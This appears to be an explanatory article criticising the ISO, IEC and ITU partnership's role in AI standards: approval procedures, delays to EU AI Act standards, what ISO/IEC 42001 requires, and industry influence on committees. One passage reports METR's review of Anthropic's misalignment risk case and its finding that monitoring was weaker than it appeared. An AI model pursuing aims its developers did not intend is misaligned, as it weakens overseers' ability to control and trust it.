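# Criticisms of the World Standards Cooperation's role in international AI governance

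## What do ISO, IEC and ITU do about AI, and why does it matter?

The World Standards Cooperation (WSC) is a partnership of the three main international standards bodies: the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). They founded it in 2001 and now use it to coordinate their work on artificial intelligence. Their standards are agreed documents containing requirements, test methods, vocabulary or guidance. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Critics object that these documents come too late for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), that they contain too little about safety, that industry and rich countries write most of them, and that ISO and IEC charge for theirs.

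### A partnership that coordinates

The WSC does not issue standards. ITU's *World Standards Cooperation* lists the WSC's tasks as strengthening the three bodies' consensus-based systems, promoting the use of international standards, settling open questions about technical cooperation, and avoiding duplicate work, with no mention of drafting. Most of the attendees listed in World Standards Cooperation (2019), the report of a meeting in Geneva that February, were presidents, vice-presidents and chief executives.

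The Standardization Programme Coordination Group is closer to the technical work. According to a presentation by ITU, each body's technical board sends it five representatives. The group's terms of reference, approved by IEC, ISO and ITU, say that members share plans for new fields of work and make recommendations to the three boards. Much of the coordination is routine. In July 2026, for example, ISO circulated a list of new projects, on subjects from 3D printing to the governance of information technology, so that the other bodies could see what was coming. ISO, IEC or ITU is therefore answerable for the content of an AI standard, and the WSC for gaps and overlaps between the three bodies.

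The three differ considerably in membership. ISO is a private organisation whose members are 170 national standards bodies, according to ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025). IEC is also private and brings together national committees from close to 170 countries. ITU is a United Nations agency with 194 member states and more than 1,000 member companies, universities and other organisations.

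ISO and IEC write their AI standards mainly in SC 42 (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42), a subcommittee of their joint committee for information technology. Each participating country has one vote there. Companies cannot vote, but their staff can take part as experts nominated by a national body, and may also help shape that body's position. International associations with liaison status can comment but not vote. At ITU, companies can join and submit proposals in their own name, but states make the final decision on texts with regulatory consequences.

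The ISO and IEC offices in Geneva rely mainly on dues from national members. Both organisations also sell their standards, to which they hold the copyright, and their national members may republish the standards and usually sell them too. ITU relies largely on contributions from states and fees from its other members, and it lets anyone download most of its standards, called Recommendations, for free. None of these budgets covers the largest hidden cost, which is the experts' working time and travel. Employers and national bodies mostly pay for that, which is one reason participation is unequal.

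### From proposal to published standard

ISO and IEC changed their procedures on 5 October 2026, so older accounts of the process are partly out of date. ISO/IEC (2026), the 21st edition of the *Directives, Part 1*, is the first single rulebook for both organisations. It takes a standard through these stages:

| Stage | Document | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary (optional) | Preliminary work item | The committee opens it; it lapses after 24 months without a formal proposal |
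| Proposal | New work item proposal | Ballot of 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens it; needs two-thirds of participating members voting, and at least four or five of them must nominate experts |
| Preparatory | Working draft | A working group of experts reaches consensus |
| Committee | Committee draft | Comment period of 8 to 16 weeks; the chair judges whether consensus exists, and may skip the stage |
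| Enquiry | Enquiry draft | Ballot of 12 weeks among all national bodies; needs two-thirds of participating members' votes, with no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | Final draft | Ballot of 6 weeks with the same thresholds; unnecessary if the enquiry draft passes without technical changes |
| Publication | International Standard | The Geneva office publishes within 6 weeks |

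"Participating members" are the countries that have committed to working actively in the committee. Other national bodies can still vote on the enquiry draft, so a quarter of the votes can block a text, even if some of them come from countries that took no part in drafting it. Abstentions and votes against without technical comments do not count.

Consensus is a separate test. It means general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, without sustained opposition on important points from a significant part of the interests concerned. The committee's leadership decides which interests those are and whether an objection qualifies. Someone who keeps objecting has a right to be heard and can appeal, but has no veto.

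The four consultations and ballots take 38 weeks at their default lengths. If the chair shortens the first, skips the committee stage and gets the enquiry draft approved without technical changes, the total falls to 20 weeks. Committees need additional time for drafting and for answering comments, and they must answer every one.

Until October 2026, each SC 42 project ran on one of three tracks, which allowed 18, 24 or 36 months to publication, with one extension of up to nine months (ISO/IEC, 2024). Projects on the 18-month track could also get faster final editing. In a circular of 1 May, ISO (2026) announced that a single 36-month limit for every project would replace the tracks. International Standards can get one extension of up to 12 months, and projects that miss the limit are automatically cancelled. The Directives also require a project to reach the enquiry stage six months before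 the limit.

The new timeline, which ISO describes as stricter, is in one respect looser for AI standards, because the time limit now covers work only up to the approval stage instead of through to publication. The remaining steps can take another 24 weeks. The rules therefore allow a project that uses its extension almost four and a half years, compared with 45 months on the longest former track, though committees must still set the shortest target dates they can. For work already under way, Hamaoka (2026) explains in *ISO/IEC Directives Part1 2026年版の改訂ポイント*, slides for Japanese participants, that projects past the 36-month limit face cancellation from 5 October, while those that already had an extension move to 36 months plus 12.

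The old system also had two shortcuts. Under the fast track, a member or liaison organisation could send an existing standard straight to the enquiry ballot. In the joint committee for information technology, an approved outside organisation, such as an industry consortium, could do much the same with its own Publicly Available Specification (PAS). A single "adoption process" has replaced both. A participating country, the committee's secretariat or a senior liaison organisation can now propose a published document from any source if the original publisher consents. An outside organisation can submit its own documents once the committee recognises it in an eight-week ballot.

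The committee then votes for four weeks on whether to begin, and the document goes to the usual 12-week enquiry ballot. If it passes and needs no immediate changes, it proceeds to publication. If it needs changes, the adoption ends, unless the submitter agreed beforehand to let the text enter the ordinary process. The value of this shortcut depends on the quality of the documents others have already written. Committees with an unfinished text of their own can instead publish a working draft as a Technical Specification or a PAS, intermediate documents that rank below an International Standard.

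### How ITU approves a Recommendation

States and other members work together in study groups to write ITU's standards, called Recommendations. ITU has two ways of approving them, and most technical texts go through the alternative approval process. Once a study group consents to a draft, ITU opens a four-week "last call" for comments. If nobody raises a substantive point, the Recommendation is approved. Otherwise the group resolves the comments and either opens a further three-week review or takes the text to its next meeting.

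ITU uses the slower traditional process for Recommendations with implications for policy or regulation. The study group determines that the text is mature, and ITU then consults the member states, which takes months. At least 70 per cent of the replies must favour taking the draft to a decision, and no member state may oppose it at the final meeting. A single government can therefore stop such a Recommendation, which no country can do to an ISO/IEC standard. On uncontroversial technical matters, ITU's last steps can be much faster than those of ISO and IEC, although the four weeks exclude the study group's drafting time.

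### How a voluntary standard gains force

Trade law gives governments a reason to follow international standards. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for the purpose. A regulation that follows such a standard is presumed, unless shown otherwise, not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade. A government that departs from the standard may have to defend its choice. The agreement does not give ISO, IEC or ITU a monopoly on international standards. Instead, a WTO committee has set six principles for developing them, including transparency, openness and consensus, and ISO/IEC present their procedures as a way of safeguarding these principles. The agreement covers goods, so it is debatable how far it applies to AI offered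 as an online service.

A legislature can go further and cite a standard in its law, and the European Union has the most developed system for this. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write a "harmonised standard" to support a particular law. Once the Commission has cited the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a firm following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, which is known as the "presumption of conformity". A firm may use another method, but it then has to show by its own means that it complies, which is usually harder and riskier.

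The EU's AI Act relies on this arrangement, and a joint CEN and CENELEC committee, JTC 21, is writing the standards for it. The committee can adopt ISO/IEC texts, with or without changes, but an ISO/IEC standard gives no presumption of conformity by itself. Evidence about delays or lobbying in JTC 21 therefore applies mainly to the European bodies, and to ISO and IEC only where their texts or working methods are involved.

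Customers can make a standard binding in practice without any law. A bank or a government department may require its suppliers to hold a certificate, which is an outside auditor's confirmation that an organisation or product meets a standard. In AI, the best-known standard that customers might require is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. It is a management system standard, which means it covers how an organisation runs its processes, such as assigning responsibility and assessing risks. An auditor who certifies a company against it has checked those processes but has not shown that any particular model is safe.

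Certifying AI systems themselves is at an earlier stage. *International Standards on AI*, a page by the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), lists a draft standard, ISO/IEC 42007, on how to design conformity assessment schemes for AI systems. National bodies could comment on the draft until 3 November 2026.

### Joint work on AI since 2024

The most visible joint product of the three bodies is a catalogue called the AI Standards Exchange Database. They proposed it in October 2024 in response to the United Nations' Global Digital Compact, which had called the month before for an exchange of information on AI standards, according to ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*. ITU launched the database on 11 July 2025 with more than 700 entries, according to Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel* (2025). It also includes work from other organisations, including the engineers'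 association IEEE and the Internet Engineering Task Force.

The total has since passed 870, according to ITU's *AI Standards Exchange Database*. That figure includes technical reports and projects still under development, so it overstates the number of standards a company could apply today. The database only links to the documents, and readers have to buy some of them. It makes duplication easier to spot but can't prevent it.

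A second project, the AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards Collaboration, works on detecting deepfakes and verifying where images, audio and video come from. IEC, ISO and ITU lead it together with other standards groups. It released a report on standards and a paper on policy options in July 2025.

The three bodies then held a summit in Seoul on 2 and 3 December 2025, following a first one in New Delhi the year before. On the opening day ISO announced more than 300 participants from 65 countries. ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026) later put attendance at about 270 people from 49 countries, which is probably the better count since it came after the event. The main result was the Seoul Statement, in which the bodies made four commitments:

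1. to build "socio-technical dimensions" into standards, meaning the ways in which AI interacts with people, organisations and society;
2. to deepen understanding of how international standards and human rights affect each other;
3. to strengthen an inclusive community of different stakeholders that develops and applies AI standards;
4. to increase cooperation between the public and private sectors in building AI skills and capacity.

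The statement sets no deadlines, names no standards to be written and does not mention frontier AI, so it is hard to say what would fulfil it or to credit it with later work. The common rulebook of 2026 applies to every subject that ISO and IEC cover, not just AI, and the draft on conformity assessment is part of SC 42's ordinary work. ITU has also acted on its own. In July, THISDAYLIVE's *ITU Set to Build Trust in AI Behaviour, Identity with Global Standards* (2026) reported on a planned ITU initiative about how AI systems behave and identify themselves.

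### The bodies' own case

The three organisations argue that shared standards turn broad principles into something engineers can build and auditors can check. Seizo Onoe, director of ITU's standardisation bureau, called standards "technical tools to uphold the principles we want to live by". In the Seoul Statement, the organisations say that standards, backed by conformity assessment, build trust, let systems work together across borders and help regulators in different countries cooperate.

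They also defend their slow process of reaching agreement. ITU says that open procedures and a worldwide network of national members make markets more likely to accept the result and make development more equitable. Sung Hwan Cho, ISO's president, told the July 2025 panel that developing countries make up a third of SC 42's membership. On the same panel, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said that the typical development cycle was "not fit for purpose" for AI, but proposed closer cooperation among the standards bodies as the remedy. According to Digital Watch, Philippe Metzger, IEC's secretary-general, said that people would measure standards organisations against "real outcomes and the real impact that our standards make".

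## Can consensus standards set safety requirements for frontier AI in time?

Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, wants formal standards for managing the risks of frontier AI sooner than ISO usually delivers them. The Forum works with leading AI developers on safety practices. Meserole made the complaint on a panel summarised by AI for Good, ITU's programme of events on AI.

The history of ISO/IEC 23894, the standard closest to the subject, supports the complaint. SC 42 first met in April 2018 and published this guidance on AI risk management in February 2023, so the project may have taken nearly five years. Lee Wan Sie, a Singapore government official who leads work on AI testing methods that she hopes to get through ISO, described a similar experience. In Digital Watch's *Setting the Rules* (2026), the record of a panel held in India that February, she hoped to finish within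 a year but added that "experience has shown us that it takes a while".

Suppose SC 42 had opened a project in December 2023 on its longest track, 36 months, and published the standard on schedule in December 2026. When the experts began, GPT-4 was the best-known frontier model. By the time they finished, OpenAI had released o1, GPT-5 and GPT-6.2, Anthropic had gone from Claude 2.1 to Claude Fable 5.2, and Google had gone from Gemini 1.0 to Gemini 4. The experts could have revised their draft along the way, but they would have had to settle most of the technical content by about June 2026, because the enquiry ballot, the approval ballot and publication take 24 weeks.

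### How late standards delayed the AI Act

The best-documented delay is in Europe. In May 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. They missed the original deadline of April 2025 and then a new one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

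The EU then amended the AI Act on 8 July 2026, through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, to postpone some of its rules. According to the regulation's preamble, late standards made compliance harder than expected, as did delays in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment systems. The rules for standalone high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026 and now start on 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the date moves from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* also lists access to standards among the reasons for the postponement. Late standards were therefore one of several causes of the 12 to 16 month delay in legal protection.

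One standard, EN 18286, has since been completed. It sets out the quality management system that the Act requires of companies providing high-risk AI. Work on it began on 3 December 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project record from the German standards body DIN. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that it gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. The project took about 19 months from start to adoption, close to ISO's old 18-month track. But 41 months passed between the Commission's request and the citation, and this project did not start until 18 months in.

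ISO and IEC may have contributed indirectly to that lost time. In September 2024, the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* reported that JTC 21 had declined to develop two key standards for the Act jointly with ISO/IEC. The European project on quality management started within three months. This sequence suggests, but doesn't prove, that JTC 21 lost time establishing that it could not simply reuse international work.

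The risk management standard, prEN 18228, is taking longer. Work began in April 2024, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management*, and DIN's public enquiry on the draft in Germany closed on 11 November 2026, 31 months later. As of October 2026, every standard the Commission had requested for the Act except EN 18286 was still in development. In July, Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, credited JTC 21 with 18 published standards, but that total includes technical reports and a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists.

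CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets the two bodies skip the final vote on a standard if the enquiry ballot is positive. They will then deal with comments from the enquiry in the next edition. This saves time, but the first edition may contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

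None of this delayed the EU's rules for frontier models. Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI have applied since August 2025, though as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standard to support them. It points companies to a code of practice instead. More than a thousand stakeholders took part in drafting the code between autumn 2024 and July 2025. That is much faster than a typical standard, and it shows that wide consultation doesn't have to take years. However, the code gives no presumption of conformity, which only a harmonised standard can provide.

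### What ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 require

A slow standard could still be useful if it contained the right requirements. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to establish, run and keep improving an AI management system, according to Longterm Wiki's *ISO/IEC 42001*. Managers adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. They assess the risks of their AI systems, including effects on people and society, and choose controls to address them. Internal audits and management reviews then check that the management system works. The organisation must justify leaving out any of the reference controls listed in the standard.

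ISO/IEC 23894 covers risk management in more detail, from identifying and analysing risks to treating and monitoring them. It is guidance that any organisation can adapt to its circumstances, according to Longterm Wiki, so it contains no requirements that an auditor could certify a company against.

Frontier safety rules typically involve three steps. A developer measures a dangerous capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. The developer then sets a threshold for that capability and commits to what it will do if a model crosses it. For each step, the table compares the two ISO/IEC documents with the EU code of practice and SB 53, a California law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026.

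| Document | Measuring the capability | Fixing a threshold | Committing to a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Requires risk assessment but names no dangerous capability to test | The organisation sets its own risk criteria | The organisation chooses its own controls |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Advice only | Advice only | Advice only |
| EU code of practice | Developers must evaluate models for specified severe risks | Developers must define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities | Developers must not go ahead if they find the risk unacceptable |
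| California's SB 53 | Large developers must publish their approach to assessing catastrophic capabilities | They must publish how they define thresholds | They must publish how they apply safeguards, and follow what they publish |

A developer could build all three steps into a management system under ISO/IEC 42001. It could also be certified without setting a threshold for any dangerous capability, because the standard doesn't require one.

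The EU and California also leave the actual threshold to the developer, but they require it to address capability thresholds explicitly and to disclose its approach, to the regulator in the EU and to the public in California. Some critics want a standard to state how much risk is too much, and the risk management standard that JTC 21 is writing for the AI Act doesn't do this either. According to DIN, the draft requires companies to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

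The EU and California also use standards differently. California's SB 53 requires a developer's published framework to describe how it incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practice, but doesn't name any. Meserole told the Indian panel that US states had required frameworks without specifying their content, leaving some of that to the standards process. The EU's AI Act lets providers of the riskiest general-purpose models rely on the code until a harmonised standard exists. Developers could therefore use an international standard on frontier risk in their California frameworks immediately, while in the EU it would first have to become a harmonised standard.

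Management standards do overlap with one part of the code, which covers responsibility for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that companies must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. An organisation that already runs a management system under ISO/IEC 42001 has a head start on this, though not on measuring what its models can do.

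### What a certificate can show

Some frontier developers have adopted the management standard, ISO/IEC 42001. At the Indian panel, OpenAI's Esther Tetruashvily said that the company had just been certified, and Lee noted that Anthropic had been too. Lee explained that certification lets a company stand out by showing that it follows a global standard, even where no law requires it.

In October 2026 the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. METR called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and after seeing evidence withheld from the public, it thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it had appeared. METR's best guess was still that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were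 limited.

The certificate covers the company's processes, while METR judged whether the evidence supported a conclusion about particular models. A company can therefore pass the audit and fail METR's test, so this case does not show that the auditor made a mistake or that Anthropic breached the standard. Finding out whether certified companies manage risk better than uncertified ones would require comparing the two groups, which one case can't do.

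### Why the EU did not simply adopt the ISO/IEC texts

In a 2024 paper for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Soler Garrido, de Nigris and colleagues found existing international standards work insufficient for the AI Act. Their main objection was that ISO/IEC defines risk in terms of an organisation's objectives, which can include its reputation and profits, while the Act addresses harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. They also wanted requirements that apply to AI systems themselves and are precise enough to check. Much of the international work instead sets general requirements for organisations.

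According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission requested EN 18286 because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system that the EU AI Act requires. The draft standard on risk management also excludes risks faced by organisations.

This is strong evidence that the ISO/IEC texts, in their current form, cannot serve as a route to compliance with the AI Act. It is weaker evidence about their general quality, because SC 42 did not write them for that law. It also concerns high-risk systems, so it doesn't settle how well an international standard could handle frontier models. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), a memo from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, comes closer to that question by comparing AI companies' own safety frameworks with international risk standards. It finds the standards too abstract, too slow to update and not designed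 for frontier AI, but it also finds that the companies' frameworks lack structure and consistency. It suggests learning from standards tested over many years in fields such as medical devices and aviation.

### The case for staying behind the frontier

One response to the criticism that consensus bodies are slow and their documents general is to give these bodies only the work that suits them. Roberts and Ziosi made this argument in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (2025), after interviewing 50 experts. The interviewees included AI standards writers, people in competing organisations such as industry consortia, and people in government and business who use standards. Roberts and Ziosi chose this mix partly because those who write standards have an interest in producing more of them.

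Their case study was fairness in large language models. Researchers know a lot about reducing bias in a system with one task, such as sorting job applications, because they can compare its decisions with an expected result. A language model, however, produces open-ended text for many purposes, and its developer updates it frequently. Many existing standards assume single-task systems. ISO/IEC's 2024 technical specification on treating unwanted bias does not specifically address language models. Standards bodies need consensus, and experts had not agreed on what fairness means for these models.

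Differences in values made agreement even harder. One interviewee said that a standard based on the "four-fifths rule", an American test for discrimination in selection, would be illegal to use in the United Kingdom. Others doubted that organisations used to settling technical disputes could settle ethical ones. Some also said that efforts to widen participation had slowed the work.

Roberts and Ziosi conclude that ISO, IEC and ITU should focus on "trailing-edge" matters (established problems and general procedures), while faster organisations, such as industry consortia and government AI safety institutes, should write the detailed "leading-edge" specifications, including methods for testing new models. For example, an international standard might require a company to evaluate its model, and a consortium's benchmark would supply the test.

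Roberts and Ziosi considered two alternatives. The first was to let newer organisations replace the traditional bodies, as happened with internet standards. They rejected it because companies needed common internet standards for their products to connect, but have much less reason to agree on strict safety rules without outside pressure. Traditional bodies can help supply that pressure through their links with governments and certification. The second alternative was to use fast procedures more often. They thought this would weaken the consensus process and still leave ISO and IEC slower than their rivals.

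Their evidence is informed opinion about one difficult subject, fairness, and they say it isn't representative of all AI standards. Disagreement over values may be a smaller problem for frontier safety, since governments that disagree about discrimination law can still agree that a model should not help build a biological weapon. But they may not agree on how much of that risk to accept, and methods for measuring dangerous capabilities are still new. The argument about speed therefore applies fairly well to frontier safety, while the argument about values applies mainly to setting thresholds for acceptable risk.

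*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares a small group of like-minded states with broader forums such as SC 42. It rates the small group high on responsiveness and expertise but low on legitimacy, and considers it suited to setting safety thresholds for frontier models. Using the small group would get thresholds written sooner but would exclude most of the countries that the models affect.

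### Replies from the defenders

Standards look less slow beside legislation. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and it will not take full effect until 2028. Treaties also have to be ratified by each state before they bind it. The Council of Europe's convention on AI took about two years to negotiate, but it contains general principles and no tests for frontier models. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because developers and regulators have faster options than a treaty, such as the EU code of practice.

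Another reply is that a standard for a process can stay useful as the technology changes. Meserole, despite his impatience with ISO, argues that companies will still need to identify, evaluate and control risks when their models change, though the specific evaluations will need updating. The International Chamber of Commerce's *AI governance and standards* (2025) adds that standards bodies regularly review their documents and decide whether to confirm, revise or withdraw them. Both points are sound, but ISO/IEC 42001 is durable partly because it leaves out the measurements and thresholds that would date quickly, so its durability doesn't answer people who object to that omission.

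Newer projects do cover testing. ITU-T F.748.44, an ITU Recommendation, covers benchmarking of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other systems build. SC 42 is working on ISO/IEC 42119-8, which covers benchmarking and red teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) for language models. Its editor is James Gealy of the nonprofit SaferAI, according to Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models*. He also edits a preliminary SC 42 project on the safety of AI models, systems and applications. MLCommons, an engineering consortium that builds AI benchmarks, is contributing to 42119-8 and says the central question is what makes a benchmark useful. Two other standards in the series already cite MLCommons benchmarks as examples, which is close to the division of labour that Roberts and Ziosi recommend.

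These projects weaken the claim that the international bodies ignore frontier testing. They address the first step, measurement, and could make results from different developers easier to compare, but someone must still set a threshold. Rebecca Weiss, who heads MLCommons, told the Indian panel that a benchmark estimates how likely a risky behaviour is under stated conditions, and that the user must decide whether the result is good enough.

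The United States has started on a standard covering more of the process. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited participants in June to work on a framework for the distinctive risks of frontier AI, including advanced cyber and biological threats. The project is national, but the United States could propose the finished text to SC 42 under the adoption process that ISO and IEC introduced in October 2026. The committee's vote, the enquiry ballot and publication would take about 22 weeks if nobody required changes, which would be fast enough to matter for frontier AI. However, people outside SC 42 would do most of the drafting, and Roberts and Ziosi warned that the lighter scrutiny in older shortcuts makes it easier for companies to capture the result.

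## Who decides what the standards say?

Companies have no vote in SC 42, but they can influence the countries that do. A committee in each country works out the national position, and a company can usually join that committee wherever it has an office. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that some large technology companies place staff in several national committees at once. Such a company can argue for the same text in each of those committees, and again in the international working group that drafts it.

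A company that influences national positions can help block an enquiry draft without swaying a majority of countries, because a draft fails if more than a quarter of the votes are against it. If 45 participating countries all voted and nobody else did, 12 votes against would block a draft. Abstentions don't count, so if 15 of the 45 abstained, 8 would be enough. The rules permit this, but Roberts and Ziosi report only influence over national positions, not a case in which a company blocked a standard this way.

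### Who takes part in SC 42

SC 42 has grown quickly. In December 2020 ISO listed 31 participating countries and 16 observers. By 2025 Roberts and Ziosi counted 45 participating countries and 25 observers. One of their interviewees called AI the most diverse standards process they had been involved in.

Membership is a poor guide to influence, though. According to the interviewees, countries of the Global North sent far larger delegations and spoke more, while members from the Global South often abstained because they had participated less in the work. Civil society groups and small companies were also underrepresented, mainly because participation requires so much time and money. One participant estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process, over half the 36 months that ISO and IEC now allow for a project. Another said that big technology companies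 pay experts to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five hours.

National standards bodies can struggle to keep experts involved. The Bureau of Indian Standards' public *List of Experts registered in sub-groups of JTC 1/SC 42* records two experts from Wadhwani AI, a nonprofit, who had offered to help with a standard and then stopped responding. One had left the organisation. India still had its vote, but it had fewer people to help decide how to use it. The Seoul Statement promises a more inclusive community but sets no target for delegation sizes, attendance or funding.

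Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that OpenAI and several other frontier AI companies were also largely absent, because they had no tradition of standards work and little reason to learn it. These developers preferred faster organisations, such as industry consortia. "Big Tech dominance" in SC 42 therefore mostly means dominance by established companies with long experience of standards. For frontier safety, the absence of some leading developers may be as much of a problem as this dominance, since their staff know the newest models best.

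### Counting the experts in Europe's committee

The most detailed figures on who writes AI standards concern JTC 21, the European committee. They appear in *Bias baked in*, published in January 2025 by Corporate Europe Observatory, which investigates corporate lobbying. CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of participants, so the Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who said they belonged to JTC 21 or whom others described as members. It added a few from conference profiles and similar pages, and interviewed more than ten people active in European AI standards.

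It found 143 people. Companies employed 54 of them and consultancies 24, together 55 per cent of the total. Another 23 (16 per cent) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9 per cent) from civil society. The remaining 29 were outside the categories it reported.

The Observatory also looked at national committees, which hold the votes on European standards:

| Committee | Members counted | Industry | Academics and researchers | Civil society |
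|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 (sample) | 143 | 55%, including consultancies | 16%, including think tanks | 9% |
| France | Not stated | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| United Kingdom | 89 | More than half | About 20% | 2 people |
| Netherlands | 52 | 30 people | Not stated | Fewer organisations than Philips has branches on the committee |

The European Commission told the Observatory that JTC 21 had more than 200 registered experts, so the sample missed at least 57. If the total was exactly 200 and everyone in the sample was a real member, the true share of companies and consultancies could be from 39 to 68 per cent. The method may also overstate the commercial share, because a consultant looking for clients has more reason to mention JTC 21 on LinkedIn than a civil servant does. The Observatory, however, saw no reason to suspect bias in who advertises their membership.

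The numbers also reflect industry in general more than the largest technology companies. Together, Microsoft, IBM, Amazon, Google and Huawei had at least 15 current employees in the sample, about a tenth of the total. More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies.

The argument that a few multinationals dominate depends more on the interviews. One expert described a meeting where people from seven countries voiced similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. A national official said that dozens of people sit on a committee, but about twenty follow the work and at most five write the text. Microsoft staff regularly headed at least three national delegations, although a head of delegation must present the position agreed at home. These accounts fit what Roberts and Ziosi heard about SC 42, but many of the interviewees were anonymous and some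 worked for groups campaigning for stricter rules.

### The complaint to the Ombudsman

In July 2025, the Observatory took its concerns to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations and working documents, make consultants name their clients, and require balanced membership, as it does for its own expert groups.

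The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she questioned the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for the content of the standards or how the European bodies produced them. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the Commission must monitor the work in detail.

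The European Commission replied on 12 February 2026. It accepted its duty to monitor and said that seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21. It had reviewed all the draft standards for the AI Act in February 2025 and found problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements. But it argued that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law, because a standard has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it, and that releasing them earlier would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. This reasoning protects public access to the finished rules but does little to help people find out who shaped them.

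The Commission also rejected applying its expert-group rules. Those rules require experts to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude companies that sell AI systems, along with much of the technical knowledge. That is a good reason not to copy the conflict rule, but a weaker one for keeping affiliations secret, since a company's expert could take part under the company's name.

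The Commission's answers on the balance of interests changed. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), it acknowledged that industry was the majority in JTC 21. A year later, it cited an internal questionnaire, launched in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

The two counts may differ partly because they treat consultants differently. The Observatory grouped them with companies, while the questionnaire may have counted some as independents. Removing the 24 consultants from the industry group lowers its share of the Observatory's sample from 55 to 38 per cent, although staff of Deloitte or EY would hardly qualify as independent. Membership may also have changed, or some groups may have been keener to answer. The questionnaire's results are on an internal platform, so outsiders cannot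 check the response rate or the categories. The Commission said it had no official statistics, and the platform's membership list shows only which national body appointed each expert.

In April 2026 Anjinho wrote again, in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She said the Commission had clarified its monitoring, but asked whether it had legal means to make the standards bodies more open. She also noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest could require the release of minutes and participant lists.

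Anjinho closed the case on 25 November. She found no maladministration, according to the case summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). The Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them and was working to involve civil society more. She still encouraged it to use its means to press for more open procedures, and suggested ways to do so. Her office announced the outcome two days later under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

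The Observatory did not establish that the Commission had failed in its duties, but it did win the Ombudsman's backing for more transparency. The Ombudsman oversees EU institutions, not private standards bodies, so her decision doesn't settle whether industry dominates JTC 21. Her suggestions are not binding.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation on European standards to replace the one from 2012 (Adach, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, 2026). OpenForum Europe, for which Adach was reporting, welcomed the proposal. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), the proposal aims to develop standards faster and represent smaller companies better.

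### How much of this applies to ISO and IEC?

The Observatory's count and the Ombudsman's inquiry concern Europe. SC 42 has no comparable public list of all its experts, although national bodies can publish their own, as India's did. The latest figures the Observatory could find for ISO came from a 2004 study, long before SC 42 existed. By that study's count, industry and consultants made up half the participants, academics less than a tenth and non-governmental organisations 3 per cent.

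Sources who knew both committees told the Observatory that SC 42 was less diverse than JTC 21. SC 42's chair is Wael Diab, whom the Observatory identified as a vice-president in Huawei's research arm, and the American standards body ANSI runs its secretariat. Company employees led many of its working groups. The Observatory also checked seven ISO/IEC standards that JTC 21 was considering and that had a named editor. Company representatives edited six of them, including two from Microsoft and one from IBM. An editor cannot approve a text alone, but writing the first draft lets them decide what the other members debate.

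ISO lists 28 outside organisations with liaison status in SC 42. They include Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, alongside trade associations and bodies such as the OECD. A civil society group can therefore take part, but if it also works on the European standards, it has to find staff for a second set of meetings.

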